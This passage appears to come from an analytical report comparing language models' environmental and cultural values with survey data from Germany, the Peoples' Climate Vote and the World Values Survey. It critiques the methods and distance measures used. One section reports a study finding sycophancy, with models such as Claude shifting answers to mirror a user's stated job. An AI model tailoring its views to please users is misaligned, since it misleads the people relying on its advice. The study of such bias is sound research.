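In 2020, alpha for the nine questions was 0.82 in the United States and 0.16 in India. The average correlation between answers to different questions was therefore about 0.34 in the United States and 0.02 in India. India's total score is thus a very poor measure of any single attitude, and Franzen and Bahr left the country out of their multilevel analysis. The World Values Survey has a similar problem. *Learning from COVID-19*, a study of disease risk and environmental behaviour, used three of the survey's questions on sacrifice in 56 societies and found alphas between 0.30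 and 0.80.

This index is therefore a poor measure for comparing a model with Indians. The model might look closer to Americans partly because its answers are consistent with one another in the way the index assumes.

### Who is greener within rich countries

In the 2020 data, people with a full university degree scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on environmental concern than people with only primary schooling who had the same income and values. Franzen and Bahr also found more concern among people who trust science. If graduates and scientists wrote a large share of the training text, a model could show more concern than the population of any rich country, for reasons largely unrelated to national wealth.

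The United States probably supplied more of that text than any other country, and it doesn't fit the general pattern. Neither education nor income had a significant effect there. Republicans scored about 0.6 standard deviations below Democrats, and trust in science also mattered. The effect of postmaterialist values was about half as large as in the other countries combined. Americans' concern for nature seems to depend more on politics than on the values Inglehart described, so a model that learned from them might have picked up the views of one side of a political divide.

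Inequality may also weaken the link between values and concern. *Endangering just sustainabilities*, by Pietsch, Eryilmaz and colleagues, cites Wang's (2025) finding that postmaterialist values and higher social status both raise environmental concern less where inequality is greater.

In 2026, Pietsch and colleagues published the largest recent study of social differences in how much people value nature, using answers from nearly 700,000 pupils in 65 countries. The pupils, mostly aged about 10 or 14, said how strongly they agreed that, for example, they care about protecting plants and animals. Those with at least 100 books at home valued nature slightly more than those with fewer. The gap was smallest in countries with little press freedom (a coefficient of 0.04) and largest in rich countries with a free press (0.14). National income alone did not explain the size of the gap.

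The study compares pupils within each country, so it can't show whether children in rich countries care more overall. It does suggest that the gap in concern between children of well-read families and their peers is widest in the kind of country that produces a lot of online text. The number of books at home reflects parents' education as well as their money, so the gap may have more to do with what these children read and hear than with growing up secure.

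## Thirty-one models answer Germany's environmental survey

Germany is a useful place to compare models with the public of a rich country, because its environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, has surveyed environmental attitudes every two years since 1996. Kunkel and colleagues took 17 questions from the 2024 survey, which 2,552 adults answered, and put them to 31 models from the United States, Germany, France and China. Most of the models gave greener answers than the average German.

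Seven questions are about feelings ("affect"), such as worry about the environment that future generations will inherit. The other ten are about opinions ("cognition"), such as whether growth has natural limits and whether everyone should accept a lower standard of living to protect the environment. The cognition questions therefore cover both beliefs about nature and willingness to make sacrifices for it. Each set of questions gives a score from 0 to 10, where 10 is the greenest.

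The models had to answer in German with only a single number. Kunkel and colleagues set the randomness of the replies to the minimum, so each model gave more or less its most likely answer. They told the models to rely on the best information available to them and mentioned that the user lived in a two-person household in a large German city. They excluded the three models whose answers depended on the order of the options, and five more that failed a test of simple facts, such as whether Paris is in Spain.

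### Above the German average

In 2024 the German public averaged 7.2 for cognition and 6.5 for affect, according to Umweltbundesamt's *Umweltbewusstsein in Deutschland 2024* (2025). Nineteen models scored above both averages, four scored below both, and eight had mixed results. Twenty-two of the 31 models were within one standard deviation of the German averages, so their answers would not be unusual coming from a German.

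The size of the gap also depends on which year's survey the models are compared with. In 2018 Germans averaged 7.9 for cognition and 7.2 for affect, so a model that answered exactly like the average German of that year would score 0.7 points above the 2024 average on both scales. Willingness to accept a lower standard of living also fell, from 82 percent in 2020 to just over 60 percent in 2024. Models learn from text written over many years, so part of the gap may reflect older German attitudes.

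The agency changed how it recruited people in 2024, which makes comparisons over time less exact. Frick, Fülling and colleagues (2026) report in *Umweltbewusstseinsstudie 2024* that the new method reached too few people with low incomes or little education. They estimate that the earlier method would have shown around 48 percent of Germans rejecting more ambitious climate targets, instead of the 32 percent found with the new one. If the survey missed that many sceptics, the real German average is lower than the survey's and the models' lead is larger.

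A model could also score well on some questions without caring about anything. Agreeing that climate change threatens the foundations of life in Germany counts towards affect, but a model could agree just because scientists do. Respondents also rate whether it annoys them when environmentalists try to dictate how they should live. The share of Germans who agreed rose from 37 percent in 2018 to 65 percent in 2024, but a model has no diet or car for anyone to criticize. Kunkel and colleagues also prompted models for the most appropriate answer based on the best information, which is a strange way to measure feelings. They think the models' attitudes largely represent the scientific consensus.

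GPT-4.1 and three versions of Claude, all among the largest models, scored especially high on cognition but rather low on affect. That is roughly what one would expect from a model that agrees with the science but tends not to say that missed climate targets make it angry.

### Which Germans the models resemble

Frick and colleagues sorted the survey's respondents into five groups by their environmental attitudes. They appear to have swapped the affect and cognition columns when reporting each group's scores, because the weighted averages match the national ones only the other way round. Averaging the two scores avoids the problem:

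| Group | Share of Germans (%) | Average of the two scores | Typical attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 14 | 8.7 | Want stricter policies and are ready to campaign for them |
| Individually sustainable | 20 | 7.5 | Try to live sustainably and favour more regulation |
| Ambivalent | 44 | 7.0 | Worried, but afraid of what climate policy will cost poorer people |
| Populist opposition | 9 | 5.8 | Deny or play down the crisis and reject climate policy |
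| Neoliberal opposition | 14 | 4.2 | Find the fear exaggerated and object to limits on freedom |

Kunkel and colleagues found that all the models tended to be closer to the first three groups than to the two opposing ones, and concluded that models lean towards progressive views. But those three groups include nearly four-fifths of Germans. Even the ambivalent group scores slightly above the national average of 6.9, because the two opposing groups lower the average. A model could therefore be "greener than the average German" and still answer like the country's largest and least distinctive group. Only models that score above about 8 clearly resemble the committed group.

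Frick and colleagues also divided people by their general outlook, age and social position. One group, which they call "postmaterial", makes up 9 percent of the sample. Its members are mostly aged 40 to 75, with a good education and above-average incomes. Sixty-nine percent of them are committed or individually sustainable, about twice the share in the whole sample. Another well-educated group, the "business-focused performers", has medium to very high incomes and cares a lot about careers and growth. Only 25 percent of its members are in the two greenest groups, and 38 percent are in the neoliberal opposition.

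So prosperous Germans disagree strongly about the environment, and their values seem to matter more than their income. Umweltbundesamt found no relationship between income and either score, and people with the lowest incomes had the highest average cognition score. This supports Inglehart's link between postmaterialism and environmental concern within a rich country, although the German label differs from a score on Inglehart's four goals. Frick and colleagues based that label partly on broad statements about life and society, some of which may already be close to environmentalism.

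Well-off Germans include business-focused performers as well as postmaterialists, so a model that had absorbed the views of the whole group should fall somewhere between the two. None of the 31 models is close to the neoliberal opposition, even though its members tend to be in high social positions. If the models did inherit their values from rich people, they must have inherited them from a narrower group, such as the postmaterialists. Kunkel and colleagues can't test this because they didn't ask the models about free speech, order or any other priority unrelated to the environment.

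### Carbon prices and household advice

The researchers also asked the models how much it should cost to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide, and how much economic damage that tonne does. Most models gave prices between 50 and 200 euros, well below the agency's damage estimate of 300 euros. Eleven gave prices of up to 100 euros, roughly what companies pay for permits in the European Union's carbon market (the average auction price in 2025 was 73 euros). Most models estimated the damage to be at least as high as the price they recommended, so many would let polluters pay less than the cost of the harm they cause.

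A model may have given a low price for reasons other than low concern for the climate. It may have discounted the future by more than the agency's 1 percent a year, which lowers the estimate, or repeated a market price from its training data. Nitrogen and phosphorus have no such familiar price, and the models' answers for them ranged from a few euros to thousands, while the agency's estimates are around 100,000 euros. Those estimates come from experts rather than the public, so the comparison doesn't show whether models would pay more than ordinary Germans.

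The models' willingness to pay was only weakly related to their affect, their cognition and the advice they gave. Kunkel and colleagues warn against reading much into the willingness-to-pay answers, since models may have misunderstood the questions or handled large numbers badly. The weak relationship doesn't prove that the questions failed, though, because Dunlap and York also found almost no correlation between people's willingness to pay and how serious they thought environmental problems were.

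The models' household advice was more closely related to their survey answers. The researchers asked them, for example, whether the user should give up flying and how many grams of meat to eat each week, and estimated how much carbon the advice would save. The savings ranged from less than 1 tonne to about 5 tonnes a year, and models with higher cognition scores generally gave advice that would save more. One exception was DeepSeek-Chat, which scored high on cognition but gave advice that would save relatively little.

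This gives the fisheries office some reassurance that survey answers are related to advice, at least when the user makes the sacrifice. That relationship may not hold for advice about whom to regulate. Kunkel and colleagues cite earlier work by van der Ven and others, who found that chatbots favor incremental, technical solutions and avoid holding powerful businesses responsible. A model that does this could score well on every German question and still recommend closing half the bay over banning industrial trawlers.

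### Telling a model who it is, or who is asking

Kunkel and colleagues tested how far three models' answers would move when the prompt mentioned a job. They used six: sustainability manager, chief financial officer, employee of a social and environmental campaign group, economically liberal politician, technology founder and scientist. In one version the prompt gave the job to the model ("You are the CFO of a large corporation"), and in the other the user claimed it ("I am the CFO"). They measured each shift as

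distance = √((change in affect)² + (change in cognition)²)

If a model drops from 8 to 7 on both scales, for example, the distance is 1.4. These are the averages across the six jobs, along with how far each model was from the real scores of the five German groups when the user described themselves as a member:

| Model | Shift when the model has the job | Shift when the user has the job | Distance from the real German groups |
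|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.03 | 1.63 | 1.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 | 2.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 2.29 |

By the same measure, German opinion moved by about 1.0 between 2018 and 2024. Claude's answers moved almost twice as far when the user mentioned a job. Its scores often fell when the user was the founder or the financial officer, though by less than when the user was the liberal politician.

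Kunkel and colleagues interpret the shifts in the "I am" version as sycophancy, a model's tendency to mirror the user's views to please them. But the survey statements are in the first person ("It worries me when..."), so when a user says they are a financial officer, the model may instead take "me" to mean the user and predict what a financial officer would say. The same ambiguity affects the main results, because a model told that the user lives in a large German city may have been guessing that person's opinions. Frick and colleagues found that city residents score higher on cognition.

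If the models were predicting people's views, they had trouble predicting those of the Germans who disagree most with the models' usual answers. When the user expressed the views of one of the opposing groups, the models lowered their affect scores but not always their cognition scores. Real members of the neoliberal opposition score about 4 on both.

How the fisheries office describes itself in the prompt could therefore affect the advice as much as its choice of model. An official who writes "I work in marine conservation" and one who writes "I represent the fishing industry" might get different recommendations about the same bay.

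### Agreement on sustainability, disagreement on AI

*Choosing a Model, Shaping a Future* (Bush, Aksoy and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 about sustainability and its relationship with AI, repeating every question 100 times. On average, all five models considered sustainability more important than AI. When they had to divide a company's budget of one million between a greener supply chain and AI for advertising, they gave the supply chain between 541,000 (DeepSeek) and 727,500 (Llama).

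That split is weak evidence that the models lean pro-environment, because advertising is easy to rank below the environment and the researchers report no human answers to the same task. They compared some of the models' other answers with those of 105 people recruited through social media, but that group is too small and self-selected to represent any national population.

The models' answers differed much more on whether AI and sustainability support each other. On a scale from 1 to 6, where higher scores mean that they do, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 and Llama 5.52. Bush and colleagues argue that the budget task confirms that such differences carry over to practical decisions, but Llama, whose answers most favored combining AI with sustainability, gave AI the smallest share of the money. Its support may not extend to advertising, but if so, the questionnaire was a poor guide to what it would fund.

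GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek also expressed the most confidence in governments and technology companies to use AI for sustainable development, the two groups that the human respondents trusted least. If these models trust authorities in general, they may too readily assume that someone will enforce a fishing ban.

Both studies limited the models to short answers. Bush and colleagues went further than most, forbidding words such as "however" and "cannot" and telling the models not to write negative sentences about the subject. These restrictions made the answers easy to count, but may have suppressed caveats that the models would have included in a normal conversation.

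### Chinese and Western models

In the German comparison, a model's greenness was not systematically related to its size, release date or developer's country. Each of the four countries had a model among the eight whose household advice would save the most carbon and another among the four whose advice would save the least. The clearest exception to the general green lean was the developer xAI, whose two Grok models were both among the six lowest scorers on affect and cognition.

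Chinese and Western models differ less than they should if models simply took on the values of their home countries. They could give similar answers because they learned from much of the same text. Kunkel and colleagues add that companies share training practices, such as using text generated by other models and optimizing for the same benchmarks. The study's design may have reduced the differences further, because every model answered German questions for a user in a German city. A Chinese model could therefore have drawn on the same German writing as an American one. Similar answers also wouldn't prove that a Chinese model had departed from Chinese opinion, since Citro found people in China more willing than Germans to bear costs for the environment.

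Comparing the models as a group with a single rich country creates a similar problem. The models gave greener answers than the average German, but people in Indonesia or Bangladesh might do the same if they were asked the same 17 questions. The models could then be closer to a poorer population than to the German one, and a survey of Germans alone would not show it.

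## Eight models compared with climate opinion in 72 countries

Locatelli and colleagues compared eight models with public opinion on climate change in 72 countries. The models generally expressed more concern than the average person, especially about future risks. But they were not clearly closer to public opinion in rich countries than in poor ones, and they were not very close to it in any country. This seems to count against the inheritance explanation, although the measure used can place a model far from people who agree with that model.

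### What people said

The human answers come from the Peoples' Climate Vote 2024, a survey by the United Nations Development Programme and the University of Oxford. Interviewers called random phone numbers in 77 countries and completed 73,765 interviews in 87 languages. *Peoples Climate Vote Report 2024* (Flynn, Tovar Jardon and colleagues, 2024) reports 1.9 million calls and a response rate of 6.8 percent. The researchers weighted the answers by age, gender and education, but that can't correct for differences in how much people care about the climate. If people who care more were more likely to stay on the line, the public is less concerned than the survey suggests, and the models' lead over the public is larger.

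In the least developed countries, 59 percent of people were more worried about climate change than a year earlier, compared with 50 percent in the G20 group of large economies. These figures measure change in worry rather than its level, so someone who was already very worried could answer "about the same". The G20 also doesn't represent only rich countries, since it includes India and Indonesia, and the averages are weighted by population. Some rich countries were far above both figures, such as South Korea at 76 percent.

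Rich and poor regions differed more clearly on other questions. Forty percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa thought about climate change every day, compared with 28 percent in western and northern Europe and 22 percent in North America. In the least developed countries, 93 percent of people wanted schools to teach more about it, but only 66 percent of North Americans did. UN News' *Global survey reveals 'truly astonishing' consensus for stronger climate action* reports that climate change had affected big decisions, such as where to live or work, for 74 percent of people in the least developed countries and 42 percent in North America.

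Experience probably explains part of this. People who reported worse extreme weather than usual were 37 percentage points more likely to have become more worried. This resembles Inglehart's pollution path, in which people respond to damage around them whatever their values.

Only one of the 15 questions is about nature beyond the climate. It asks how much the respondent's country should do to protect and restore nature, for example by planting trees or protecting wildlife. Worldwide, 81 percent of people answered "a lot".

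### Measuring the distance

The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Grok-2, Llama 3.1, Phi-3.5-mini, Ministral, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek. The Llama, Ministral, Qwen and DeepSeek versions were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and all eight models are now well behind the best available. Each had to answer in English with a single letter. Locatelli and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters with each country's answers, using the Jensen–Shannon distance. If *p*ᵢ is the share of people who chose option *i*, *q*ᵢ is the model's probability for it, and *m*ᵢ is the average of the two, then

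distance = √(½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ))

Suppose that 60 percent of an imaginary country's people want to do a lot to protect nature, 30 percent a little and 10 percent nothing, while a model puts all its probability on "a lot". The calculation goes as follows:

1. The averages for the three options are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05.
2. The country's sum is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.8) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.15) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.05), which is 0.151.
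3. The model's sum is 1 × log₂(1/0.8), which is 0.322. Options with zero probability add nothing.
4. Half of each sum, added together, gives 0.236. The square root is 0.49.

The researchers averaged this distance over the survey's questions. The median distance from a model to its nearest country was 0.34, compared with 0.13 between geographically or culturally similar countries. The researchers then grouped countries into the G7 (seven rich democracies), BRICS (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), OPEC (oil exporters) and ASEAN (Southeast Asian countries). The models weren't clearly close to any of the four groups, though they should have been unusually close to the G7 if they had absorbed the opinions of rich countries.

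Models also did not necessarily resemble the people of their home country. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave notably different answers from Chinese respondents. Only 17 percent of people in China thought about climate change every day, one of the lowest shares among the countries surveyed, so a model that expressed much concern would match them poorly.

### Why a certain model looks far from everyone

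In the example, the model gave the country's most popular answer and still ended up at 0.49. Here is how other sets of answers compare with the same country:

| Answers (a lot / a little / nothing, %) | Distance from a country split 60/30/10 |
|---|---|
| A model certain of "a lot" (100/0/0) | 0.49 |
| A country where "a little" is most popular (30/40/30) | 0.28 |
| Random guessing (33/33/33) | 0.28 |
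| A less certain model that leans the same way (75/20/5) | 0.14 |

The measure puts random guessing much closer to the country than a model that agrees with its majority. When a model is completely certain, the distance depends only on *p*, the share of people who chose the model's answer:

distance = √(1 − ½[(1 + *p*) log₂(1 + *p*) − *p* log₂ *p*])

A model that always gives the same answer would be within 0.13 of a country, the typical gap between similar countries, only if about 97 percent of people there gave that answer too. If about 79 percent did, the distance would be 0.34, so a model could be that far from its nearest country while giving the same answer as most people there.

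This problem can also distort which country appears nearest, because a model that always gives the same answer will be closest to whichever population agrees most on that answer. Suppose a model learned from North Americans that schools should teach more about climate change, and always says so. Its distance would be 0.44 from North America, where 66 percent agree, but only 0.19 from the least developed countries, where 93 percent do. A model that took its view from a rich population could therefore appear to resemble poor ones. This may be why Locatelli and colleagues found that the models' answers were closer to those of developing countries on schools and international cooperation than on other questions.

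The study doesn't report how certain each model was, but other work suggests that models are often too certain. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, measured the spread of answers to the World Values Survey on a scale from 0 (everything on one option) to 1 (an even split). People averaged 0.77, while three models averaged between 0.17 and 0.51. On the three other sets of opinion questions they tried, GPT-4o's answers were also much too concentrated.

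Some of this certainty seems to come from post-training. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict the answers of groups of people. Instruction tuning, a form of post-training, improved predictions on questions where most people agreed but made them worse where people were divided, partly because it narrowed the models' answers. So a model might learn a rich population's mix of opinions in pretraining, then keep only the most common view during post-training.

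The measure should count a model's certainty as a difference from people if the goal is to replace survey respondents with a model. That certainty matters less for finding out whose values a model has. The fisheries office, for example, wants to know whether the model's advice would suit the families, and a model at a distance of 0.49 could still be giving the families' most popular answer.

The measure also ignores the order of the options. If everyone in one country says "a lot" and everyone in another says "a little", the distance is 1, the same as if everyone in the second country had said "nothing".

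### Which countries the models fall near

The second half of the study relies on averages. Locatelli and colleagues numbered the options for 14 questions, computed an average answer for each model and country, and ran a factor analysis. Three factors explained 69 percent of the variation. The researchers read a lower score as more concern:

| Model | Daily life | Future actions | Present actions |
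|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.05 | 4.91 | 4.18 |
| GPT-4o | 4.36 | 4.84 | 5.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.44 | 4.88 | 6.42 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 5.19 | 5.06 | 3.99 |
| Grok-2 | 5.87 | 4.77 | 7.73 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 6.03 | 4.99 | 4.82 |
| Ministral 8B | 6.36 | 5.38 | 6.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.53 | 6.12 | 7.10 |

Most of the models don't fall near any country. Llama and Ministral do, but only at the edge of the cluster of countries, and the study doesn't name the countries closest to them. Some models score close to some countries on single factors, but their combinations of scores don't match any country's. Unlike most of the models, Llama showed less concern about climate change in daily life than people in most countries.

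The models' certainty also affects this analysis, though less severely. With the options numbered 1, 2 and 3, a country split 80/15/5 averages 1.25, while a model that gives the first option 100% probability scores 1. Even the greenest country has some dissenters, so a model that agrees with the majority everywhere can fall outside the cloud of countries.

The "present actions" factor is a doubtful measure of concern. It depends mostly on how well people think their country and big businesses are addressing climate change, and the survey lists "very well" first. If the researchers numbered the options in that order, a low score mainly reflects satisfaction with those efforts. In Saudi Arabia, 81 percent of people said their country was doing well, and only 25 percent had become more worried, the lowest share in the survey.

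The order of the options could also make models look greener than they are. Eleven of the 15 questions list the greenest answer first, including all seven about future policy, on which nearly all the models showed more concern than most countries. The hotel study found that small models tend to pick the first option, and Locatelli and colleagues don't mention shuffling the options. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of research on simulated surveys, cites an experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and others in which many models' answers moved towards an even split once the order was random.

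The climate study found a related effect, in that all eight models tended to favour options close in meaning to the question. The correlation between an option's distance from the question and its probability ranged from −0.28 to −0.54. These effects probably don't explain all of the models' concern, because Kunkel and colleagues removed models that were sensitive to option order and still found most of the rest greener than the German public.

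A more basic problem is that several questions ask about the weather in the respondent's community, the decisions their family has made, or whether they worry more than last year. A model has no community or family, so it has to guess how some person would answer, and the prompt doesn't specify which person.

### Asking a model to answer as a citizen

The researchers told GPT-4o and Llama to answer as a typical citizen of each country. This often brought the answers closer to those of real respondents, particularly for GPT-4o. But it failed for Pakistan, and Llama's answers got no closer for several countries in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. In some cases the instruction moved the answers further away.

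A model whose answers move closer to a country's opinion may still fail to predict what individuals there think. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, gave the same versions of Llama and Qwen the profiles of real respondents from 30 European countries. When the profiles contained only a few basic facts such as gender and age, Qwen's average answers were essentially uncorrelated with the real differences between countries (median correlation −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, but adding more personal detail gave no consistent improvement. The models could barely predict how individuals within a country differed.

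Averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries predicted national averages more accurately than the models did. Wang concludes that a country's name triggers a general assumption about that country. This assumption could come as easily from what foreigners write about the country as from what its people think. If a model answers correctly as a Kenyan, that shows it has some information about Kenya, but not that Kenyans influenced its default values.

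### Other methods, other neighbours

Libovický's results for Americans show how much a model's apparent similarity to a population depends on the way a researcher asks. This table gives the average squared difference for all four of the small models in that study, so lower numbers mean more similar answers:

| Model | Score only, most likely reply | Score only, sampled replies | Reasoning first, most likely reply | Reasoning first, sampled replies |
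|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

Qwen is closest to Americans in the first column, Mistral in the second and fourth, and LLaMA in the third. Libovický recommends letting models reason before answering and sampling at least 100 replies, since many earlier studies used ten or fewer. Locatelli and colleagues avoided the sampling problem by reading probabilities directly, but their models couldn't reason first. Reasoning brought sampled answers closer to people's for three of the four models in the table and moved EuroLLM's further away, so the climate study may have understated how similar its models were to some populations.

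The choice of distance measure also affects the results. Libovický compared squared differences with another common measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, across countries and languages. The two measures correlated strongly for Mistral (0.83) but only weakly for LLaMA (0.28). *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which compared models with people in security surveys, found that a chi-square measure ranked the models very differently from the Jensen–Shannon distance.

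A researcher can avoid concentrated probabilities by asking a model to state what percentage of people would choose each option. These percentages usually match human answers better, but Liu and colleagues found that they were too evenly spread. Judged by its stated percentages, the model OLMo had Mongolia as its second closest match among 66 countries and regions, because Mongolians' own answers were nearly even. When three models predicted a group's opinions, the option they gave the highest percentage was, on 37 percent of questions, different from the one they would pick.

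Liu and colleagues therefore combined the two methods in a weighted average. On average across six models, this moved Mongolia down 11 places, Germany up 12 (from about 28th to 16th) and the Netherlands up 15. Germany and the Netherlands are rich countries of the kind that models should resemble if the inheritance explanation is right. The models hadn't changed, so whether a study finds them especially close to such countries may depend on its method.

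### What the missing resemblance counts against

The climate study counts against the simplest form of the inheritance explanation, in which a model absorbs the average opinion of rich countries. This can be seen without the distance measure, because people in North America and western Europe gave less green answers on several questions than people in poor countries. A model that copied them should look less concerned than the average respondent worldwide, but most of the models looked more concerned. Qwen's distance from Chinese respondents is also evidence against the idea that each model simply has its home country's opinions.

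The comparison is much weaker evidence against the idea that the models' values come from a particular group within rich countries. Locatelli and colleagues compared models only with national totals, and they note that models might resemble people of a particular age, education or religion. They also cite Lee and others, who found that GPT models' views on global warming resembled those of liberal, well-educated Americans with higher incomes. Such a group could hold greener views than others in their country and supply more of the training text.

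The study also can't show whether the models have postmaterialist values, because the survey had no questions about free speech, public order or rising prices. A model could share rich countries' priorities on all of these and still be far from every country's opinion on climate change. In World Values Survey tests, which cover a wider range of values, models' answers are closer to those of rich populations.

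Asking these 15 questions in a better way would remove some of the doubts, but the survey would still be poor at distinguishing rich populations from poor ones. Majorities in nearly every country gave the same green answers on most of the policy questions. One exception was how fast to replace fossil fuels. Support for a quick switch was 89 percent in Italy, Nigeria and Türkiye, 53 percent in the United States, 33 percent in Laos and 16 percent in Russia. A model that favoured a quick switch would therefore match Nigerians as closely as Italians, and Americans much less closely.

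## World Values Survey tests of resemblance to rich populations

Models' values are usually closer to those of rich countries than to those of poor ones, though this was not true of their views on climate change. Most of the evidence for this general resemblance comes from the World Values Survey, which asks about family, religion, trust, politics and much else. If models learned a broad set of values from rich populations, they might have learned concern for nature too. But this is an inference, because most of the questions in these tests have nothing to do with nature.

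### Which letter of WEIRD matters

Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values Prevail?*, measured each WEIRD trait separately to find which best predicts how closely a model's answers match a country's. They gave GPT-3.5 Instruct 47 questions about social values and attitudes, and told it to answer as an average person in an unnamed country. They then compared the probabilities it assigned to the answer options with people's answers in 64 countries and territories.

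Their measure was the Wasserstein distance, which, unlike the Jensen–Shannon distance, takes the order of the options into account. For a question with *n* options,

distance = Σ |*P*ₖ − *Q*ₖ| / (*n* − 1)

where *P*ₖ is the share of people who chose one of the first *k* options, and *Q*ₖ is the model's probability for those same options. If everyone in a country says "a lot", a model that always says "a little" is at a distance of 0.5, and one that always says "nothing" is at 1. The measure still penalizes certainty, though. In a country split 60/30/10, a model that is certain of the most popular answer and one that guesses at random are both at 0.25.

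These are the slopes when all five letters compete to explain the distance. A negative slope means that countries with more of the quality are closer to the model:

| Letter | How Qi and colleagues measured it | Standardized slope |
|---|---|---|
| Western | Western or not, following Huntington | −0.32 |
| Educated | Average years of schooling | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Industrialized | UN index of industrial performance | 0.01 (not significant) |
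| Rich | National income per person | −0.47 |
| Democratic | Freedom House rating of political rights | −0.13 (not significant) |

Income was the strongest predictor, but its lead over "Western" is uncertain. The reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.16 for each slope, roughly the size of the difference between the slopes. "Western" was coded as 1 or −1, so a Western country was 0.64 standard deviations closer than a similar non-Western one. An income difference of about 1.4 standard deviations corresponds to the same gap.

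Better evidence that wealth matters comes from grouping the countries by how well the model matched them on each question. The model matched two groups clearly better than the rest. One contained English-speaking countries and parts of Western Europe and Latin America, and the other contained Russia and the main East Asian countries and territories. The members of the second group are relatively rich, educated and industrialized, though they aren't Western.

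Qi and colleagues also looked for signs that the resemblance came from training data. The number of internet users in a country was unrelated to closeness, so a large online population doesn't seem to be enough. Internet freedom, which covers access, censorship and users' rights, accounted for roughly a quarter of the link between income and closeness. This is plausible because people who fear punishment may not write down what they think. But the East Asian and Russian group matched the model well without especially free internet, and most of the link with income remained unexplained.

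Naming a country in the prompt brought the model's answers only slightly closer to those of people in that country, and the answers still matched those from rich countries better.

Qi and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 Instruct, a very old model, because newer ones, such as GPT-4, refused more questions and gave probabilities too extreme to compare with people's answers. Their result therefore needs confirming with current models and other methods.

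### What the cultural map measures

Many of the other tests use the Inglehart–Welzel map, which reduces a country's values to a position on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and measures how much importance people give to religion, authority and traditional family norms. The other runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end prioritize economic and physical security, while people at the self-expression end prioritize tolerance, participation and quality of life.

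*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the four-goal postmaterialism index among the map's ten inputs. The index belongs to the self-expression axis, together with happiness, trust in other people, willingness to sign a petition and acceptance of homosexuality. The other axis uses the importance of God, acceptance of abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and whether children should learn independence rather than obedience and faith.

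None of the ten inputs is about nature, though descriptions of the map can easily suggest otherwise. *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries*, for instance, describes self-expression values as including a "high priority to environmental protection". That may be reasonable for people, whose concern for the environment tends to go with the other values on this axis. It isn't safe to assume the same of a model, because a model's answers don't always correlate as people's do.

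*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) has a related problem. It used GPT-4o to judge which of two replies showed more self-expression values, and it defined those values to include environmental protection. A reply could therefore count as more self-expressive just because it was greener. The measure may be fine for sorting replies, but a high score isn't independent evidence that a model's pro-nature values come from self-expression values.

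A model's place on the map also doesn't show which of the four goals it chose. Suppose the five self-expression inputs have equal weight, and a model scores one standard deviation above average on happiness, trust, signing petitions and accepting homosexuality, but one below on postmaterialism. Its overall score is (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6, which puts it well into the self-expression half even though it prefers order and stable prices. Developers who train a model to sound cheerful and trusting might raise its score without making it more postmaterialist. The model's choice among the four goals would therefore be a better test of the inheritance explanation than its position on the map.

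### Where models fall on it

In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models on a map of 107 countries. The models clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, which Tao and colleagues attributed to the training data. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test with 12 models. Two refused too many questions to be placed. The others had these average positions, on a scale where the average country is at about 0.4 on the first axis and 0 on the second:

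| Model | Survival (low) to self-expression (high) | Traditional (low) to secular-rational (high) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi 6B | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | 2.11 |

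All ten models, including the four from Chinese developers, are on the self-expression side of the average country. Their positions on religion and authority vary much more. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only 2026 model in the table, is the closest to the average country.

The prompts told each model that it was a human being, often an "average" or "typical" one. A model that accurately reproduced the answers of the average person in the world would land near the middle of the map, but most of these models landed far from it. They may have answered with their own default values, or they may treat the average human being as someone from a rich country. Either could affect the advice a model gives. A model that treats the average person this way might advise the fisheries office badly unless someone described the families to it.

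Each model's position is also unstable. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the questions in a friendly tone and a combative one, and tone alone could move a model by up to 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from one another. Both tones tended to push models further towards self-expression. For 42 percent of the combinations of model and question, rewording and resampling produced more variation than the typical difference between models. The general lean towards self-expression holds despite this variation because it appears in every model, but rankings of the models mean little.

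*The Economist* ran a larger test in 2026, with 25 models. According to the investor Tunguz, most of them were in the self-expression half, far from the populations of most countries. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were in almost the same place, although one is American and the other Chinese. DeepSeek's R1 and V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the traditional–secular axis. Grok was an outlier on the traditional side.

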